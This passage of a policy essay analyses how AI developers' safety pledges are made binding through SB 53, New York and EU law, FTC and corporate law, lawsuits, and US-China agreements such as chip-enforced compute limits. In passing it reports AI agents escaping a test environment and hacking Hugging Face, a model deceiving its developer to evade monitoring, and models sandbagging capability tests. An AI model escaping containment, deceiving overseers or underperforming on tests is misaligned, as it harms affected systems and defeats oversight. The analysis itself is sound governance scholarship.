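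Excessive rigidity explains the 2024 revision better than the later ones. The fixed three-month interval and precise safety margin were technical details that proved poor in practice, much like MTOPS. The promise to pause, by contrast, referred to unacceptable risk rather than any particular technology, and Anthropic had left the ASL-4 safeguards so vague that they could hardly have gone out of date. In version 3.0, the company complains that lists of future safeguards are "overly rigid". That is a good reason to stop writing such lists, but not to stop promising adequate safeguards of some kind. Google also removed a ban on building weapons that had not become obsolete.

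Anthropic's own explanation, that it had made its promise alone, fits version 3.0 better, and also fits OpenAI's clause and Google's conditional framework. But Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", and its old policy already had an escape clause in case rivals were careless.

That escape clause had a gap, because Anthropic could use it only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. A company slightly ahead of its rivals might reach the threshold first and be unable to use the clause, even if they were only a few months behind. By early 2026 Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so this could realistically have happened. Version 3.0 closes the gap in Anthropic's favour by requiring a leader to hold back only if there is clear evidence that nobody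 else is close. Anthropic could have made a narrower change by keeping the pause and extending the escape clause to cover rivals that were, say, within six months of the threshold and had refused to match its safeguards.

Joint promises aren't enough either. Sixteen companies gave the White House the same commitment to protect their models, and most of them disclosed nothing to show they had kept it. The chemical companies in Responsible Care signed a shared set of principles and improved more slowly than companies that hadn't. In both cases, a company that ignored its promise could expect the others to say nothing, because they couldn't check or penalize it. The September 2026 accord adds auditors but no penalty, so it will test whether better checking alone makes companies keep their word, provided that somebody publishes what the auditors find.

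## When the law makes a company keep its own pledge

A government can make a developer's safety pledge legally binding without writing the safety standard itself. It can let each developer write its own framework, then require the developer to publish and follow it. California did this in SB 53, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has a stricter version.

The approach suits legislators who don't yet know what good safeguards look like. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that lawmakers who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, officials check the companies' claims, and legislators can draw on the results when writing later laws.

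### What SB 53 requires

The main duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection against theft and risks from models that the company uses internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law doesn't set how strong the safeguards must be.

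Other clauses deal with changes, reports and penalties:

- **Changes.** The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute doesn't define the term.
- **Reports.** By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow the framework.
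- **False statements.** The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.
- **Penalties.** A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A court might find several violations in one episode, since the statute doesn't specify how to count them.

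Legislators weakened the bill's enforcement provisions before passing it. An earlier version required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

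The attorney general therefore depends heavily on what companies publish and what their staff report. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

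### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely tracks SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

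New York copied California's duty to follow the framework and the 30-day rule almost word for word. But the New York State Senate's text requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which makes a vague framework riskier. The act also creates an office, funded by the large developers, that can make rules to implement it and add reporting requirements. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

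The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes duties in the AI Act concrete, according to Williams and Freund. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory must keep its framework up to the state of the art, set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. California and New York have no equivalent to that last requirement.

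The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

### Dropping a promise to pause

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to pause training if a model reaches a dangerous capability before safeguards are ready. On 1 March the board votes to remove the promise.

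| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must disclose | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a log of what changed and why |
| To whom, and when | The public, by 31 March | The public, by 31 March | The Commission's AI Office, within five business days |
| Who can stop the change | Nobody | Nobody, though the new office can ask for more information | Nobody can veto the text, but the Commission can act against the model if the developer breaches the AI Act |

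If the developer had left the promise in place and trained the model anyway, California's attorney general could have sued it for ignoring its own framework. Because it changed the framework first, it can go ahead with the training. Its justification for the change doesn't have to satisfy anyone, so it could say that its competitors haven't made the same promise, as long as it isn't misleading the public about its reasons.

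The 30 days also leave a gap, because SB 53 doesn't specify when a new version takes effect. The developer might resume training on 2 March and tell nobody until the 31st. The attorney general could argue that the old framework still applied until the developer published a replacement, and that leaving the old promise on the website was misleading. If the developer won, a rival holding back its own model for six weeks because of the promise could learn of the change with only 12 days left.

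Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. It published the new policy and its reasons for the change, so the change would have met the law's disclosure rule even if that policy had been the company's legal framework.

The same change would be harder to make in the EU. A signatory that deleted the word "pause" would still have promised not to proceed with a model that failed its risk criteria. It could loosen the criteria, but the AI Office could object that they no longer reflected the state of the art. It could also leave the code, but it would then have to show in another way that it met the Act's requirements. The EU's approach protects the public more than the state laws do, but companies have to predict what the AI Office will accept.

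A state could make these pledges more reliable without setting the safety standard itself. It could let companies adopt stricter frameworks immediately but require six months' public notice before weaker ones take effect. Rivals would then know that a promise to pause would last at least six months. Someone would have to decide which changes counted as weaker, which can be difficult. For example, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause and added regular Risk Reports in the same revision.

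### Whether companies promise less

When the law lets a company choose its promises and then punishes it for breaking them, the company has a reason to promise less. For example, its framework might commit it only to "consider appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to violate.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the two separate lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it would risk in a legal document, but readers may not realise that the more ambitious document has less legal force.

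The compliance framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be completely separate. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which is also a fair description of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an attorney general might argue that both documents bind the company. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just what is in the compliance framework.

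OpenAI has already relied on unclear wording in its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. If courts accept such clarifications, a company could narrow a promise once it became inconvenient, without formally changing its framework.

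There is little evidence so far that the laws have made companies promise less. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause. The penalties are also too small to do much to discourage companies from making promises or to get them to keep them. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise, a single maximum fine of $1 million adds $100,000 to the expected cost of making it, which would hardly deter a frontier developer. The same fine would not persuade a developer to keep a promise that costs $50 million.

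Some companies may promise more than before because they now have to address all ten topics. *Trust but Verify* treats how detailed frameworks should be as a question California still has to settle. Requiring specifics would make it harder for companies to rely on vague promises, but it would also make ambitious promises riskier for them.

### Deception law

A company can also face legal action for breaking a purely voluntary pledge. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that break their own privacy policies. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier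 privacy order.

A company can usually avoid being held to a pledge by changing it before changing its behaviour. The FTC set one limit on this in 2004, when it took action against Gateway Learning. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones.

This reasoning would be harder to apply to a promise to pause. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices, and most people don't choose a chatbot because of its developer's plans for future models. Employees who joined because of the pledge relied on it more heavily, but Section 5 mainly protects consumers. The FTC can also decide not to act, so the protection depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agency.

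### Contracts, charters and trusts

A developer could put its pledge in a contract. For example, a bank that bought access to a model might insist that the developer keep its current safeguards for three years. The bank could sue if the developer didn't, but it could also agree to waive the requirement in exchange for a discount. The public would have no say, because people outside a contract usually can't enforce it. Rival developers could agree to delay releases, but that might break antitrust law.

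A federal contract can also release a company from a pledge. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. So if a developer's framework ruled out some use of its models but a federal contract required that use, the developer might escape the state's penalty.

A company can't drop a mission in its charter as easily as it can change a policy. OpenAI's charitable foundation controls its business, and state attorneys general supervise charities. After the deaths of young people who had used chatbots, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI is deployed safely and that they would enforce this, according to MLex. But the mission is so general that reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular release violated it.

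Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and those shareholders may gain the most from a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further check. Williams and Freund explain that the trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on how little its models add to existing risk. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

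A company could write a specific promise to pause into its charter, so that removing it would take a shareholder vote. That would protect the promise from executives under pressure to release a model, but not from investors who also wanted the model released.

### The November 2026 lawsuits

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private parties can sometimes sue under it, whereas under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. Two cases in November 2026 used the Unfair Competition Law against AI developers in very different ways.

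California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack in July, when hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

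The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, but not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The older laws let the state challenge what OpenAI told the public, even if its framework contained no relevant promise. OpenAI could revise its assurances now, but that wouldn't undo any earlier deception.

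Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which could be a serious obstacle for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

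If the nonprofits won, a company couldn't escape the court's order by rewriting its policy. It would have to appeal, persuade the court to change the order, or hope that legislators changed the law. The order would bind all five companies at once, which would remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least with respect to those rivals. But developers outside the case, including those in China, wouldn't have to pause.

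The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that publishes a frank risk report may therefore supply evidence for a case against itself, which gives it a reason to be less frank next time. But it can't stop disclosing risks altogether, because SB 53 requires summaries of its risk assessments and securities law requires it to warn investors about serious risks.

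## What rival states can rely on

US courts can't stop a developer in China, so for the two countries to slow AI development together, each government would have to make a promise to the other and carry it out through its own laws. If the US promised that no American company would train a model above a certain size, China would want to know which statute, regulation or order put the limit into effect, and how easily the US could change it.

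### Cheating and changing course

China might worry that an American company, or the Pentagon, would secretly train a model larger than the agreed limit. It might also worry that the US would openly and lawfully drop the limit, by withdrawing from the agreement or repealing the rule behind it. Inspectors could help uncover secret training, and a duty to give a year's notice before withdrawing would soften a change of policy, but neither measure would protect against the other risk.

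Flexible domestic rules mostly add to rival states' worry that policy will change. Chinese officials watched the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip by letter and reverse itself within three months. They would have little reason to expect a limit on AI training to last longer if it were imposed by the same kind of letter.

Discretion over enforcement adds to both worries. An American agency could quietly stop penalising companies that exceeded the limit without the US withdrawing from any agreement, and China might not find out for months.

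But a rigid domestic law isn't always more reassuring, because a government may have to change its own rules to keep a promise. If the two countries agreed to lower the limit as algorithms improved, an American statute that fixed the old number would put the US in breach until Congress amended it.

### How flexible terms help governments agree

Almost every trade agreement has an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a concession, such as a low tariff, without violating the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model to explain why. In the model, two countries keep their tariffs low because each expects the other to retaliate if it raises them, but neither government knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in future. Without an escape clause, a government under unusually strong pressure breaks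 the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. The clause lets that government raise tariffs for a short time, accept a penalty and then lower them again. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day.

The penalty for using an escape clause has to be large enough to deter routine use but small enough that a government would rather pay it than leave the agreement. In a hypothetical example, staying in an agreement is worth 50 to a government over the coming years. Breaking the rules would gain it 5 in an ordinary year and 60 in a severe recession. If any breach ends the agreement, the government will comply until the first severe recession and then leave. If it can instead pay a penalty of 20 and stay, it will comply in ordinary years, use the clause in the recession and comply again afterwards. With a penalty of 3, it would use the clause every year. With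 a penalty of 55, it would do better in a severe recession to abandon the agreement than to pay.

Trade rules offer several ways out, some more burdensome than others. A government that uses the main escape clause has to compensate the exporting country or face equivalent retaliation. It can avoid this by accusing the exporters of selling at unfairly low prices, so some economists regard antidumping laws as "a poor man's" escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to use the less burdensome ways out more often.

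Escape clauses can also make an agreement easier to reach. Governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for decades, so a chance to temporarily depart from those terms lowers the stakes.

An end date can have the same effect. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which used export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. They agreed on quotas for a limited period and revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Between the first agreement and the last, Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The US disliked cartels but feared that its Latin American neighbours' economies would collapse, and it would probably have refused to join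 without an end date. The cooperation lasted about 25 years, even though each agreement expired.

Koremenos tested this idea on 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One set of coders judged what problems each agreement faced, and another recorded its terms. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about future conditions. Governments chose end dates more often as uncertainty rose, as Koremenos also reports in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had an end date (Koremenos, *(Re)discovering the continent*, 2016).

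The typical agreement in the sample had no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner expected governments to use end dates less often than escape clauses, because renegotiating an agreement is more burdensome than invoking an escape clause. The sample suggests their expectation is wrong outside trade, though it didn't cover general trade agreements, where escape clauses are most common.

Koremenos's figures are better evidence of how governments write agreements than of how well the agreements hold. Some governments may choose an end date because they want to be able to leave easily.

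### Why rivals may want firmer terms

A country that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again with little lasting effect, but a state that exceeded a limit on AI training for a year might gain a lead that its rival never closed. It would then have no reason to return to the agreement, and its rival might be unable to enforce a penalty. The escape clause in the example above works only because the agreement is still worth 50 after the recession. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clause.

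Rival states can also face a hold-up problem. Suppose China agrees to dismantle some of its largest computing clusters if the US does the same, and either side can withdraw with six months' notice. If China finishes first, the US gains more from withdrawing than it would have before. China may therefore refuse to dismantle anything unless the US commits for longer, and the US has the same reason to distrust China.

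A fixed end date also causes trouble. If both governments know that a limit will end in December 2030, each has a reason to spend 2030 preparing for what comes next and to suspect the other of doing the same.

Even so, governments may resist firmer terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. American and Chinese officials may each expect their own country to be further ahead in AI in five years. If so, both would hold out for an easy exit, even though each would feel safer if the other couldn't leave.

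Koremenos argues, in reply to people who prefer permanent promises, that governments often accept such promises because they are vague. She argues that the temporary coffee agreements required the US to change its existing behavior more than the UN convention against racial discrimination did, which the US ratified and which has no end date.

### How long American promises have lasted

The US can join an agreement as a treaty, which needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which doesn't. In 2019 the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long the two kinds lasted, using American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and the State Department's yearly list of those in force. Treaties were less likely to drop off the list in any given year, even when he controlled for the president, the subject and the partner country. He concluded that a treaty signals a more serious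 commitment.

Koremenos objects that Nyarko ignored how long the parties intended each agreement to last. The executive agreements he studied include many short deals to supply food to developing countries, which the parties often replaced with new ones on updated terms. Among the 76 agreements in her own sample that included the US, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date. This is a strong objection to treating every expiry as a failure, but neither study isolates how likely the US is to leave an agreement early, which is what a rival most needs to know.

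Four nuclear agreements show how differently such promises can end.

| Agreement | Senate approval | In effect for the US | How it ended for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Yes | 1972–2002 | Withdrawal with six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Yes | 1988–2019 | Withdrawal with six months' notice |
| New START | Yes | 2011–2026 | Expiry |
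| Iran nuclear deal | No | 2015–2018 | President's announcement |

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. UN inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump announced in May 2018 that the US would leave. In March 2015, before the deal was made, 47 Republican senators had written to warn Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

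The 2015 Iran nuclear deal protected the other parties from Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran from a US withdrawal. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to shield Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. When the US left, Iran could do little except exceed the deal's limits on its nuclear program, which it began to do in 2019.

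The US Senate votes on whether to join a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties it approved, including the ABM and INF treaties, without asking it. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences and allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. When President George W. Bush withdrew, he argued that the US needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty.

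Both worries arose over the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the US had to rely on intelligence that it couldn't fully share. The US left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

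New START capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and gave each side up to 18 inspections a year. It ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments agreed to two days before the 2021 deadline. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would stay within the caps. The two governments had five years' notice that the treaty would end in February 2026, but they had no replacement when it did. The coffee exporters had used their end dates to renegotiate, but they all wanted the cooperation to continue.

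These cases fit Nyarko's finding, since the only agreement without a Senate vote was the shortest-lived. But four famous endings are weak evidence about the average agreement, and most of the difference may come from how bitterly Americans disagreed about Iran.

### Treaties with a procedure for updates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for updating its "schedules", the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

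| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties can change quickly | The timetable for chemicals already covered | Technical matters in the annexes, including the lists |
| What needs a full amendment | Adding new chemicals | Changing the main duties |
| How a quick change passes | By consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote that includes most developed and most developing countries | On the executive council's recommendation, if no member objects within 90 days; otherwise the full conference decides |
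| Delay before it takes effect | Six months | 180 days |

A quick change to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and a party must circulate a proposed change six months before the meeting that will decide on it. A company that makes refrigerators can therefore follow the evidence and see a change coming. This quick procedure also can't add a chemical that the protocol doesn't already cover.

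Flexible domestic rules made the American promise under the Montreal Protocol more credible. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals whenever the parties to the protocol sped up theirs. The agency could keep the US in line with a stricter schedule without a new vote in Congress, but it could not use this power to relax the rules. A rival considering an AI agreement might want the US to pass a similar law.

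The chemical weapons procedure has worked even between hostile governments. In March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the lists. Britain blamed Russian agents, and Russia denied it. The US, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to the lists. Russia made its own proposal and objected to theirs, so the question went to the full conference, which adopted additions from each side by consensus in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the lists since the convention began in 1997.

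The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, so governments knew in the meantime that Novichoks were illegal as weapons. The parties could argue about the list without reopening the ban itself.

An AI agreement could use a similar division. The main text might forbid training the most powerful models without agreed safety tests, and an annex could set the compute threshold, which a joint panel would review every year. But the Novichok additions took effect 27 months after the poisoning. Even at the low estimate mentioned earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost twelvefold in that time, so an AI agreement would need a much faster procedure.

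Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect than cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air measurements can't detect a training run. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which makes leaving expensive. The US and China already restrict each other's trade in AI technology, so each would have less left to withhold if the other left an AI agreement.

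### What the US and China have agreed on AI

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The White House called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and promised another exchange "by" November, while China's State Council promised one "in" November.

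Matching accounts from the US and Chinese governments have some value, because the two governments don't always give them. After a summit in May, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on goals for Iran and North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires anyone to show restraint. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel could still prevent some misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing could not independently check this, though it might learn over time whether such explanations were true.

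In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that the talks should show each side what the other fears and is doing about it, and that the governments should keep the talks separate from their economic dispute. She reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, so this separation may be difficult. Amodei welcomes the incident channel but wants the US to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which seems likely to confirm this suspicion.

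The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second.

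Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

In Lohmann's terms, Shenzhen was closer to the conversation over dinner than to the wedding in church, and other governments would struggle to identify a breach. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower, clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting.

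In November 2026, governments at the UN decided to draft rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017. The US and Russia have resisted binding rules, so the text may not be legally binding.

The drafters could follow the chemical weapons model by putting a lasting duty of human control in the main text and technical definitions in an annex. Verification would remain a problem, because the same drone might wait for human approval or attack without it, depending on its software.

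### Chips that keep their owner's promise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical answer to both worries. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could read everything passing in and out of the chip. That processor could confirm, for example, that a model's training had used less than a set amount of compute, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

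The second processor could also enforce rules. For example, it might prevent a chip from taking part in any training run above an agreed limit. The design would determine whether the chip's owner alone or a group of states acting together could change the rules. The processor could also require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived, which would let the states revise the rules as the technology changed.

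This device would make it nearly impossible for a government to back out of a commitment. Two states could set their chips to enforce a limit until a fixed date, so that neither could lift it early on its own. A new president could denounce the agreement, but the chips would still block the forbidden work until that date.

The states could avoid a sudden lapse by renewing the limit well before that date. Suppose that in January 2027 they set it to last 18 months, until July 2028. In July 2027, with a year still to run, they extend it by six months, to January 2029, and they repeat this every six months. If one of them refuses to extend, the existing limit still lasts a year, which gives the other time to negotiate or prepare. By contrast, New START had only two days left when the two sides agreed to extend it. Renewing even earlier would give more warning, but a badly chosen limit would also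 bind both states for longer unless they agreed to change it.

The proposal has serious weaknesses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simple rules. The device would have to withstand attacks by a determined national government, which could study captured or purchased chips for years. Each state would also have to trust the factories that made the devices.

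Chips already in use don't have these devices, and a state could build new chips without them. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few American H200 chips while it tried to develop its own supply. If only American chips had the devices, they would therefore cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls to help drive adoption, but the AI diffusion rule, which they cited as an example, lasted only a month after they published.

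A limit on compute would also allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Safety tests could in theory replace the limit, but a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They say the same about proving that a military drone contains the chip its owner claims, since the owner could swap the chip during a war.

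Required updates could give rival governments a new way to hold each other up. If both governments had to approve every update, either could refuse during a crisis and shut down the other's data centres three months later, along with its own. A state that feared this would want its chips to keep working without an update, under the last rules both sides approved. But then neither government could force a change when the rules went out of date.
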